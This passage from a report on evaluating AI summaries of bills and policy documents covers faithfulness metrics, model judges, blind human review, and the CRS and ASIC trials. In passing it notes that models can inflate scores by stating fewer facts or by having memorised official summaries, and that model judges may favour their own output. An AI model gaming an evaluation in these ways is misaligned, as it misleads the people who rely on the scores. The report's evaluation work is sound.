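*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. All three hold poorly for policy documents. People disagree about what "significant" covers, a €5,000 fine matters more than a poster prize, and a consultation report consists largely of conflicting views.

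### Model judges

A model judge receives the source, the summary and an instruction, and returns a label, a score or a list of faulty words. It needs no special training, and the person running it can change the instruction to look for particular faults.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark in which AI judges first disqualify responses that don't fulfill the user's request, then decide whether the rest are fully grounded in the document. A response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim. The current version of the benchmark averages the verdicts of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to rate their own output more favorably.

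### Three scores for one summary

The faulty emissions summary yields seven atomic claims.

| Atomic claim | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| The reports concern emissions | Supported | Supported |
| The reports are annual | Supported | Supported |
| Operators submit the reports | Supported | Supported |
| The reports are compulsory | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The law covers all facilities | Unsupported | Unsupported |
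| Reporting will drive investment | Unsupported | Supported |
| The aim is to punish polluters | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Score | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The lenient checker finds the Minister's forecast in the source and accepts it as fact. Under the FACTS rule, the summary fails with either checker.

If the model writes a longer summary that keeps this sentence and adds 17 correct claims about definitions, deadlines and the reporting form, the strict score rises to 20/24 (0.83) and the lenient score to 21/24 (0.88). But the summary still contains all four faults, and a plant manager who acts on them will make the same mistakes as before.

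The score also depends on how the checker splits the text into claims. Separating "the aim is to punish" from "operators are polluters" lowers the strict score to 3/8, or 0.38. Merging the first two claims into "the reports are annual emissions reports" lowers it to 2/6, or 0.33. Scores from programs that split text differently are therefore not comparable.

These seven claims are different from the seven slips in the summary. The missing exemption and the missing speaker aren't claims, so neither appears in the table.

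### Why added interpretation gets through

A checker may accept a plausible inference because it fits the model's background knowledge. In FaithBench, a set of 750 AI summaries of 75 passages, annotators labeled an addition "benign" if the passage didn't contain it but world knowledge supported it. The guess in the dialogue experiment that Johnny was Greg and Betsy's son resembles these additions.

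In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested their own judge, FaithJudge, on these summaries. It labeled 50 of the 84 benign ones as consistent with the source. When they gave it "benign" as a third option, it applied that label to only 10. A summary that adds a likely but unstated motive for a law could be labeled consistent in the same way.

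Some benchmarks leave such cases out. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that prompt writers for FACTS Grounding were told to avoid requests that need tone analysis or "interpretation of author intent". This makes the answers easier to judge, but a good score is then only weak evidence about whether a model invents purposes.

A program that splits a summary into claims for checking can drop the speaker. An accurate sentence such as "The Minister expects reporting to encourage investment" may become the atomic claim "reporting encourages investment". A strict checker will then reject the sentence even though it is accurate, while a lenient one will accept a sentence that presents the Minister's expectation as fact. The splitting instruction should require each claim to keep its speaker, modal verb and conditions.

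Most of these scores also ignore omissions. *FActScore* measures precision, not recall, and warns that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. The FACTS judges would disqualify an evasive summary such as "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too." They are less likely to disqualify a detailed summary that leaves out one exemption, so the coverage check is still necessary.

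### How well checkers agree with people

Tamber and colleagues compared many checkers with human labels on four collections of summaries. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Random guessing scores about 50%. The table gives results for checkers that judged whole summaries. MeetingBank, which covers city council meetings, is the closest of the four collections to policy work.

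| Checker | FaithBench | MeetingBank | Average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 50.3% | 57.4% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 55.7% | 78.8% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt | 68.8% | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 62.5% | 81.6% | 77.4% |

FaithBench is deliberately hard because it uses passages on which earlier checkers disagreed. The selection used two of the checkers in the table, HHEM and GPT-4o, so their FaithBench results may be unfairly low.

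FaithJudge did much better on FaithBench, with a balanced accuracy of 84%, though that figure excludes the benign and questionable summaries. It relied on nine other human-labeled summaries of the same article, which few offices will have for a new bill. Showing a judge some labeled examples is still worthwhile, because FaithJudge caught more unfaithful summaries as the number of examples grew.

The FACTS team tested its judges against people on 320 responses, and the published percentages imply that 252 were grounded and 68 weren't.

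| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
| Passing everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 79% |

Accuracy is the wrong figure to ask a vendor for, because a judge that passed every response would have the highest accuracy but catch no ungrounded ones. GPT-5 missed about a third of the ungrounded responses, and Gemini missed about half. More than half of the responses that each judge flagged as ungrounded were actually grounded. These were still among the best of the 13 judge and prompt combinations the team tried.

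The newest comparison, *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), tested seven detectors on 6,461 texts, over half of them summaries, and used an F-score to measure how well each detector found the faulty sentences. GPT-5-mini with reasoning on had the best overall score, 0.69. On summaries alone, MiniCheck was slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini (0.74 against 0.73). On FaithBench, GPT-5-mini again scored highest, but only 0.49, compared with 0.38 for MiniCheck and 0.35 for AlignScore.

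Scores on the easier collections can be misleading. In one set of older summaries, 91% contained errors, so a detector called PsiloQA got the highest score, 0.91, by flagging nearly everything.

Huang and Lane also found that GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 of 10,066 passages that people had marked as faulty. GPT-5.4 sorted these misses and attributed 64% to human labeling errors. The rest were overgeneralizations (14%), unsupported details (11%), misattributions (7%) and subjective language (3%). Three of those four categories closely resemble faults that matter in policy summaries. But nobody checked GPT-5.4's sorting by hand, and it may be biased in favor of a model from the same company.

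Reasoning helped every model tested both with and without it. It raised the small model Qwen3-4B's score for finding the exact faulty words from 0.30 to 0.44. An office that uses a model judge should therefore leave reasoning on, even though it costs more.

### The Vectara leaderboard

Buyers often see hallucination rates from Vectara, an AI company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarize. Vectara asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles, some about law or politics, and instructs it, "Do not infer." Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarize.

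When the current version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. CodingFleet (2026), a secondhand source, lists May 2026 rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Most of these models now have successors.

Capable models may do worse because they infer more, which the prompt forbids. They may also write more complex sentences that HHEM misjudges. Choosing between these explanations would take human labels for the same summaries.

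The rankings are rough. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work or worked at Vectara, compared the previous leaderboard with FaithBench's human labels for ten models. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed six. The current leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may do better than the open version on that test. A difference of one or two percentage points is still a poor reason to choose a model for summarizing bills.

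### When the human labels are wrong

All these agreement figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but some labels are wrong. Most collections have one label per summary, and researchers assume that annotators failed a summary if any sentence in it was unsupported. *Averaging Bias* tested this assumption by having five model judges rate each sentence in four collections. In two collections, the human labels followed the average sentence rating more closely than the assumed rule for all five judges. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

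Annotators seem to pass summaries that are mostly right. In one collection, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed. A reviewer checked 28 of the flagged sentences and found that 22 were unfaithful. A program that averages can therefore agree with people more than a stricter program does while being worse at checking faithfulness.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed cases from two older collections where GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the human label. When both models disagreed with the label, the two adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other.

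That is encouraging for model judges, but the design favored them. The adjudicators were members of the research team and saw the models' reasons before deciding. If they couldn't agree, a vote settled the case, and the two models each had a vote. A fairer test would hide the models' answers until the adjudicators had decided.

### Tests on legal and government text

Most of the evidence so far comes from news. The results for legal and government documents are fewer, and they point in different directions.

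*CourtPressGER* (2025) tested models that turn German court decisions into press releases. A model judge's scores for ten model set-ups closely matched human rankings, with a correlation of 0.94. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found much weaker agreement on U.S. government reports, where a model judge's accuracy scores had a rank correlation of 0.22 with human ratings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On scientific papers the correlation was −0.35, so the judge tended to give higher scores to summaries that people rated lower.

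The German result is about the average quality of whole systems, where errors on individual documents can cancel out. It supports using a judge to choose between models, which is much easier than deciding whether one sentence about one clause is right.

The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) questions how closely model judges match the way legal experts assess quality. One remedy it describes is splitting a long legal answer into small "legal data points" so that the judge considers correctness and omissions separately, as a lawyer would. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes checking whether a summary preserves the structure of the arguments in a debate. This could catch a summary that leaves out what a speaker was arguing against, but so far it is a proof of concept on European Parliament debates.

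No published test appears to measure how often a model judge detects that a summary of a bill has left out who made a claim or invented a purpose. The closest evidence on changes in legal force is Baral's test on Quebec statutes, in which the model judge was lenient when "may" became "must".

### Five separate counts

An office can get more useful numbers by counting each kind of fault separately. The table shows five such counts for the faulty emissions summary.

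| Count | What to list | What counts as a fault | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Opinions and forecasts in the summary that the source credits to someone | The speaker is missing or wrong | 1 of 1 |
| Intent | Purposes in the summary | No passage states the purpose | 1 of 1 |
| Cause | Causal claims in the summary | The wording is stronger than the source's | 1 of 1 |
| Legal force | Powers, duties and bans in the source that the summary mentions | The summary changes one into another | 1 of 1 |
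| Scope | Limits and exceptions on those provisions | The summary drops or changes the limit | 2 of 2 |

The Minister's forecast appears in two rows because it contains two slips, a missing speaker and a verb that is too strong. The scope row counts two slips because the summary omits both the word "covered" and the exemption. The exemption was missed in the atomic claims check but is included here because the list of limits comes from the source. The rows record six of the summary's seven slips. The seventh, the value word "polluters", would need a row for editorialization, which is worth adding if the summaries are for the public.

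Adding 17 correct claims doesn't remove any of these faults, though it may lower the share of faults in a row, for example from one in one to one in five. The office should therefore report the number of faults as well as the share, and never average the rows. An average could rate a summary "80% faithful" when four rows have no faults and the fifth has a changed duty that someone needs to correct before the summary goes out.

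A model judge can produce a first draft of these counts if it gets one row at a time and has to quote the words from both texts. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested model judges on short hotel descriptions and found that some systematically marked too many errors and others too few.

The office can test its own judge by planting faults in accurate summaries. It can take ten summaries, make five copies of each, one for each row, and put one fault of that row's kind in each copy, such as changing "may" to "must" or deleting "the Minister said". It can then run the judge on all 60 texts and count how many of the 50 faults the judge catches and how often it flags the ten originals. If the judge catches nine of the ten changed duties but only three of the ten deleted attributions, it can screen for legal force while a person checks the attributions.

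## Scoring by human reviewers and trials before adoption

People who check for attributions that a model judge misses will also miss some. Reviewers get tired, know some laws better than others, and disagree about how much a word like "polluters" matters. Before an office sends out AI summaries, it should have people score a sample of them under rules written in advance. The U.S. House's AI guardrails, published in the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) series of reports, similarly call for thorough testing before deployment and regular reassessment afterward.

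Two public bodies have disclosed the results of trials of AI on policy documents, and AI did badly in both. The models tested are old, and one trial is hard to interpret because little about it is public.

### Setting up a blind review

An office that wants to know whether a model could summarize its policy documents should test it on a random sample from last year's work, because a hand-picked set tends to leave out the awkward documents. Each document then gets two summaries, one by a staff member and one by the model, with the same instruction and word limit. Without the staff summaries as a baseline, the office can't tell whether faults in 10% of the model's summaries are more than its staff would normally produce.

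Someone who isn't a reviewer gives all the summaries the same layout, removes giveaways such as "Claude responded", and replaces the writers' names with code numbers. Two reviewers then read each summary separately, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Otherwise, a reviewer who distrusts AI may look harder for mistakes in the model's summaries, and one who campaigned for the tool may check them less carefully.

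It also helps if nobody reviews both summaries of the same document, because the second is easier to check once a reviewer knows the source. With four reviewers, one pair can take the staff summary and the other pair the model's, and they can swap for the next document. At the end, the office should ask the reviewers to guess who wrote each summary. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the review wasn't really blind.

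Reviewers label each sentence as sound or by the kind of fault it contains. The fault labels can be the five from the emissions example (attribution, intent, cause, legal force and scope), plus editorialization, fabrication and plain error. Omissions have no sentence to label, so reviewers record them by checking the summary against the subject expert's list of important provisions.

CRS used accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity as its criteria. Recent studies of legal summaries offer others, such as error types (Le) or coverage of a court's key arguments (Elaraby and Litman). Broad criteria like CRS's work better when each comes with questions that a reviewer can answer by comparing two texts. The questions below are examples and do not come from CRS.

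| Criterion | Questions for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is every power still a power and every duty still a duty? Do the limits, dates and numbers match? |
| Objectivity | Does any word praise or blame without a speaker? Does any purpose lack a passage behind it? |
| Relevance | Does the summary include each provision that the expert listed for this reader? |
| Coherence | Can the reader follow it without opening the source? |

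### Grading how serious a fault is

A count of faults isn't much use if a clumsy synonym counts as much as a lost exemption. Hagar and colleagues and the EBU's journalists both graded faults by seriousness. For policy summaries, the grade can depend on what the reader might do because of the fault.

| Grade | Likely effect on the reader | Example from the emissions summary |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Would act the same way and hold much the same view | "Yearly" moved to a place where the sentence reads awkwardly |
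| Serious | Would misjudge who holds a view, or how strong the evidence is | "Will drive investment", with no mention of the Minister |
| Critical | Could break the law, lose a right or spend money needlessly | "Forcing" for "may require"; no mention of the exemption |

As with the coverage check, the grade depends on the reader, so the reviewers' guide has to name one.

### Settling disagreements

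Suppose the model writes "large increase" where the law has "significant increase". One reviewer flags "large" because it drops the reading about health, while the other accepts it as a fair synonym. Both should record their first answers before they talk, and the office should keep those answers because they are the only evidence of how far the reviewers agreed independently.

The two then discuss the sentence with the source open. If they still disagree, a third person who also doesn't know the author decides and writes down the reason, which might be "flag a synonym if it rules out a reading that would change the result for somebody". The reason goes into the guide, and the reviewers recheck earlier sentences it affects. The model under test shouldn't get a vote, although two models did in the study by Atasoy and colleagues.

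### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two reviewers have labeled 100 sentences, with these results:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 12 | 6 |
| First reviewer clears | 6 | 76 |

They agree on 88 sentences. That sounds impressive, but most sentences are sound, so two people who flagged sentences at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, then:

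> κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Each reviewer flags 18% of the sentences and clears 82%. By chance, both would flag 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.2% and both would clear 0.82 × 0.82 = 67.2%, so the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is about 0.705. The observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.705) ÷ (1 − 0.705), or about 0.59. This is somewhat higher than the 0.46 for the legal experts who rated summaries of court decisions.

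Two reviewers can have the same 88% agreement but a much lower kappa. If both flag 2 sentences, both clear 86 and each flags 6 that the other clears, kappa drops to about 0.18. A vendor who advertises "88% agreement between experts" should therefore also give the four numbers in the table.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 18 faults, or two thirds. If the first reviewer caught two thirds of all the faults, the 18 they flagged imply a total of 27. Together the two found 24, so about three remain. (Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches in the same way.) The estimate assumes that every flag is correct and that the reviewers miss faults independently. Two colleagues with the same training will probably miss the same subtle faults, in which case more than three remain.

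A low kappa early on usually means the guide is unclear. It's worth having both reviewers score ten practice summaries first, then fixing the guide before starting on the real sample.

### How many summaries to review

Hagar and colleagues found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers, or 30%. If those 40 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's hallucination rate would run from about 18% to 45% by Wilson's method. The same rate in 400 answers would narrow the interval to about 26% to 35%.

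The calculation should count summaries rather than sentences. A model that misreads one definition may get four sentences wrong in the same summary, and counting those errors separately makes the result look more certain than it is.

Even if reviewers find no critical faults in 60 summaries, the true rate could still be close to 5%. At a rate of 5%, the probability of finding none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the office can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. At 1,000 summaries a year, a rate just under 5% would mean nearly 50 summaries that could lead someone to break the law or lose a right. To lower the limit to 1% at the same confidence, reviewers would need to check about 300 summaries without finding a critical fault.

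Sixty documents with two summaries each and two reviewers per summary require 240 readings. At half an hour each, that is 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. An office that can't spare that time can still run a smaller trial, but it should use the result only to reject bad tools, since 15 good summaries are weak evidence that the next one will be good.

### Fixing the pass rule first

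The office should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees a score. By the time the results arrive, someone will have paid for the tool, promised it to a minister or objected to it in a meeting. It then becomes tempting to downgrade a critical fault to serious, or to drop a difficult document from the sample.

A rule for the 60 AI summaries might be:

> The model passes if reviewers find no critical faults and no more than six summaries with a serious fault.

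This rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A model with a true critical-fault rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of producing 60 summaries without a critical fault, so the first half of the rule would reject a fairly good model almost half the time. The office may accept that if the summaries go straight to the public. If a lawyer will actually read every draft first, the office could allow one critical fault and rely on the lawyer to catch the rest.

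Reviewers should apply the same rule to the staff summaries. If those summaries fail too, the rule may be too strict, or the office may have a problem it didn't know about.

A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the trial results may not apply to later summaries. The office should record the exact version it tested and review a few summaries every month.

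### The CRS trial

CRS has a strong reason to want help with bill summaries. Twelve analysts write them, and thousands of bills have no summary or get one late, according to *Mix and Match* in the congressional newsletter First Branch Forecast. FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* reports that Robert Newlen, then interim director of CRS, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the service was looking at "five models" for the job and had "a whole set of criteria" for them to meet. Politico had announced AI bill summaries for its Pro subscribers that January, and Newlen also said that the examples CRS reviewed "did not pass the test".

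CRS's own results became public two years later. Newlen (2026), by then acting Librarian of Congress, reported them in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee dated 12 May. CRS and LC Labs, the Library's group for technical experiments, had evaluated six language models and judged fewer than 3% of 3,000 AI summaries acceptable.

CRS director Karen Donfried discussed the trial with the Committee on House Administration on 25 June 2026. She said that CRS had used about 1,000 bills and that the vast majority of results fell short of its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, FedScoop reported.

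### When CRS ran the tests

Published accounts differ on when the testing took place. FedScoop, covering the hearing, reported that CRS tested six models "over two years". First Branch Forecast instead described six products "released over the last two years" and reported that Donfried's written testimony put the testing in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024).

Other records fit fiscal 2024 well. The Committee on House Administration noted in October 2023 that LC Labs was experimenting with bill summaries. In its report covering April to June 2024, the committee added that many of the Library's AI experiments needed more work before they were good enough to use. The phrase "two years" may have originally referred to the age of the products.

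CRS therefore probably did most or all of the testing in fiscal 2024, though only a secondhand account of Donfried's testimony gives that date directly. Even if the tests did take two years, they had probably ended by the fall of 2025. According to Newlen, CRS turned to a different approach after the experiment and wrote a detailed plan for that approach in the first half of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

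The result applies to public AI products from around 2023 and 2024, and perhaps not the best of those. CRS used the free versions of popular platforms, according to First Branch Forecast, and the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5 until May 2024. CRS doesn't appear to have named its six models. The "fewer than 3%" figure is therefore not a success rate for AI in 2026, though newer models might also fail.

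### What fewer than 3% could mean

Fewer than 3% of the 3,000 summaries passed, which is fewer than 90. The uncertainty is mainly about what CRS measured, because the sample is large enough that chance has little effect. If exactly 90 had passed, the 95% interval would be about 2.4% to 3.7%, or somewhat wider after allowing for several summaries of the same bill.

Six models summarizing 1,000 bills each would have produced 6,000 summaries, but there were only 3,000. Each model may have summarized half the bills, or some may have summarized many more than others. CRS hasn't explained which, so it is hard to compare the models.

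A summary presumably had to meet all four standards to count. If 40% of summaries met each standard, and meeting one had no bearing on meeting the others, only 2.6% would have met all four (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). That would call for better models all round. It is also possible that nearly all the summaries were coherent, relevant and objective but nearly all failed on accuracy, in which case better source material might be enough.

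The source material may have been incomplete. First Branch Forecast reported that Donfried said at the hearing that a bill summary also has to cover how the bill would change the law. A model that received the bill but not the statute it amends would have to rely on its training for the contents of the statute. CRS doesn't appear to have published its prompts or described what else the models had access to.

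Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026) quotes a milder description that Newlen gave at the hearing, "some models successful, some not". This is hard to reconcile with the 3% figure. If each model wrote 500 summaries and one model wrote all the acceptable ones, its pass rate would still be below 18%. Newlen may have meant that some models did better than others, or had a different test in mind.

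Several other useful results don't appear to be public, including each model's pass rate, the failures under each standard, and how serious the failures were. A summary that needed one word changed may have counted the same as one that reversed the bill's meaning. It isn't clear whether two people reviewed each summary or whether they knew that AI had written it. The Library of Congress's public page on its AI experiments lists a project to add place and subject terms to legislative data but contains no report on this trial.

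The biggest gap is the lack of a human baseline. CRS could have mixed in summaries by its own analysts and scored them the same way. Perhaps 95% of those would have passed, or perhaps 60%. If it was 60%, the standard was so strict that people often missed it too. The models' 3% would still be terrible, but an editor could fix many of the 97% that failed.

Newlen and Donfried both described the trial to Congress while asking for money, including funds for a platform on which the Library could train models with legislative data. The request gave both officials a reason to stress how badly existing public tools had done. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and an agency that wanted to promote AI might have withheld it.

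### CRS's next steps

After the trial, CRS stopped trying to get a finished summary from a model in one step. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had broken the work into steps and was looking for those where AI could help. One of the first is working out which bills are heading for a vote, so analysts can start on those. According to First Branch Forecast, the written testimony lists seven such uses and predicts a significant increase in the number of summaries current staff can produce.

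This is a sensible response to a low pass rate. If a tool wrongly predicts that a bill will reach the floor, an analyst writes a summary earlier than necessary, which takes some time but misleads no one. The plan depends on funding, and Newlen warned that it would very likely become obsolete if CRS couldn't start in fiscal 2027.

CRS and the Library's technology office also plan to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop. That year began in October 2026, and no results appear to be public yet. Each product can run several models, so a useful report would include the model version and date of every test.

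Running the same 1,000 bills again would show how much of the original failure came from the old models. But CRS publishes its summaries on Congress.gov, and newer models' training data may include them. A model that has memorized the official summary of an old bill could score well without being able to summarize a new one. CRS could avoid this by adding bills introduced after the models' training ended and comparing the scores on old and new bills. It could also supply the existing statute with half the bills to find out how much the missing law matters.

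### The Australian trial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, ran a much smaller trial in early 2024 that did include a human baseline. Amazon Web Services carried out the trial with ASIC, using Meta's open-weight model Llama2-70B to summarize five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms. ASIC staff summarized the same submissions, and assessors scored both sets of summaries without being told which was which.

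The model's summaries received 47% of the available points, compared with 81% for the staff's. The assessors complained that the AI summaries missed nuance and put the emphasis in the wrong places, which are faults of interpretation and selection.

With only five documents, the result would be weaker than it sounds even if the staff won on all five, because one of two equally good writers would win all five comparisons by luck about 6% of the time. But the 34-point gap is large, and the complaints match what other studies have found, so the result probably holds for that model.

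Llama 2's input limit is now mostly of historical interest. The model could take in about 4,000 tokens, only a few pages, so it couldn't read a long submission in one piece. Newer models can take in far more. A model that can read the whole document has a better chance of judging what matters in it, although the evidence on emphasis shows that newer models still sometimes get this wrong.

| | CRS | ASIC |
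|---|---|---|
| Date of tests | Probably October 2023 to September 2024 | Early 2024 |
| Models | Six, not named | Llama2-70B |
| Documents | About 1,000 bills | Five submissions |
| Blind scoring | Not disclosed | Yes |
| AI result | Fewer than 3% of summaries acceptable | 47% of points |
| Staff result | None published | 81% of points |

The percentages in the table measure different things. CRS counted the summaries that were good enough to publish, while ASIC added up points. A summary with 47% of the points would almost certainly fail a publication test, and one with 81% might too. ASIC's staff lost nearly a fifth of the points on their own summaries, which is a good reason to want the human baseline that the CRS results lack.

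### Better results on narrower tasks

No government body appears to have repeated ASIC's blind comparison using a recent model and published better scores. The successes officials report are mostly on other tasks. Newlen said AI pilots at the Library had made catalog data more accurate and reduced manual work, though the statement gives no figures. CRS uses AI to sort public comments on proposed regulations into supportive, neutral and opposed, according to First Branch Forecast.

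Sorting comments is easier to test than summarizing a bill, because each comment has one label and a second person can check a few hundred in an afternoon. Sorting errors also tend to do less damage. If the tool puts 20 of 4,000 comments in the wrong category, the totals hardly change, whereas a missing "unless" can reverse the meaning of a summary written for a tenant. An office with no experience of AI could reasonably start with sorting, as long as it doesn't treat good sorting results as evidence that the tool summarizes well.

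An office that has run a full trial should keep the documents, the staff summaries, the reviewers' guide and every label. Testing a new model then takes 120 new readings instead of 240, plus a few old staff summaries mixed in so that reviewers can't assume every summary is machine-written. Some of the documents should be new each time, for the same reason that CRS needs new bills.

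## How added interpretation affects decisions

The Congressional Research Service held back its AI bill summaries because so few met its standards, but anyone in Congress can get one from a chatbot in seconds. There is good evidence that many legislators and officials now use AI for tasks like this, and that a summary's framing can shift readers' opinions. However, there is almost no evidence about whether a vote has ever changed because a summary added a motive the document didn't state or left out who made a claim.

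### Who uses AI summaries

Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 U.S. federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In the survey, 27% said AI had informed their views on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 42% said they used it for background research. The share of state legislative staff who use AI for legislative work rose from 20% to 44% in a year, according to Pluribus News (2025).

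Washington Post reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft Copilot in 2025, and staff now use about half of them. House guidance bars staff from entering constituents' data or letting AI finalize legislation, but most of the staffers interviewed didn't know the rules. Nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them.

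Some offices have built their own tools, as Representative Self's staff did. In his statement published by the Committee on House Administration, Chairman Steil gave no figures on that tool's accuracy.

COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a survey of EU parliaments, found that 18 parliaments or chambers used AI to draft or summarize documents, and only five used it to analyze legislative proposals. The Italian Senate is among the 18. Under its earlier plan, described in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Document summarization for enhanced accessibility and comprehension* (2024), public bill summaries were to include each bill's "key points, objectives and implications". The last two invite interpretation, since many bills don't state their objectives and hardly any state all their implications.

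Ministries use similar tools. The British government's Redbox could turn material into a "Cabinet Note" and had over 6,000 users in mid-2025, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. The government was winding it down by that October, as staff moved to commercial products. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry said he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts structuring his thoughts as private use, but then outsiders can't find out what the chatbot contributed.

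### Documented use and documented harm

The "Claude responded" summary from Representative Luna's office is the best-known case. A staffer had pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defense bill. Cooper (2026) reported in *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling* that Luna at first said her team had used Claude only to check spelling and grammar. She later defended the staffer, telling the Post there was "nothing illegal about him doing a summary".

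This case shows that the office used a model and pasted its output carelessly. The news accounts don't report that the summary misdescribed the amendment or that a colleague relied on it. Readers normally see little sign of such use, and without the stray words nobody outside the office would have known that a model was involved.

The U.S. tariff announcement of April 2025 is a stronger candidate for harm. Observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls this case "admittedly unprovable", and the formula is simple enough that officials could have found it without a chatbot. Even if they did use one, it would have been giving advice rather than summarizing a document.

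An Iowa school district let a model's reading of a law influence a decision when it used ChatGPT to screen library books, but it asked the model to judge the books rather than summarize the law.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that congressional lawyers say fixing a bill drafted by AI takes longer than drafting one themselves. AI summaries could shift work in the same way, with one office saving an hour and another spending two on corrections. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

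The lack of a proven case in which added interpretation changed a decision is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. To prove one, an investigator would need the source, the model's summary, the note based on that summary, and an honest account of why someone voted as they did. Offices rarely keep all of these, let alone publish them.

### How an added claim could travel

The following chain is invented. It starts from the Minister's statement about the emissions law.

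| Step | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory statement | "The Minister considers that reporting will encourage investment in cleaner equipment." | None |
| AI summary | "Reporting will drive investment in cleaner equipment." | The Minister and the doubt disappear |
| Briefing note | "Main benefit: investment in cleaner equipment." | The reference to the statement disappears, and "main" adds a judgment |
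| Speech | "This law is bringing investment to our district." | A forecast becomes a present fact, with a place added |
| AI summary of the debate | "A member said that the law is bringing investment to the district." | None |

The last row is the most troubling. The summary is faithful, names the speaker's role, and would pass every check for attribution. But the claim now has a new source, and someone who traces it will reach the speech and probably stop there, three steps short of the Minister's original hope.

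Researchers have observed the first change many times, for example in the TikTok tests. The evidence for the later steps is indirect. Alessa and colleagues cite research in which experts accepted a language model's suggestions with little revision. Okumura describes a review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are most likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental strain, as an aide with six bills to cover before noon would be. No study appears to have followed a single claim from an AI summary to a vote, so the chain as a whole is an inference.

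An experiment could test the last link. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* describes a trial in a state legislature where a staffer for the Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one-on-one about randomly selected bills. The researchers could compare the positions the same legislators took on bills with and without a briefing. A similar trial could randomize whether the briefing is prepared from an AI summary or from the bill itself.

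### How framing changes readers' opinions

The largest relevant experiment is by Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and a control group's pages had none. The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

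| Outcome | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behavior | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

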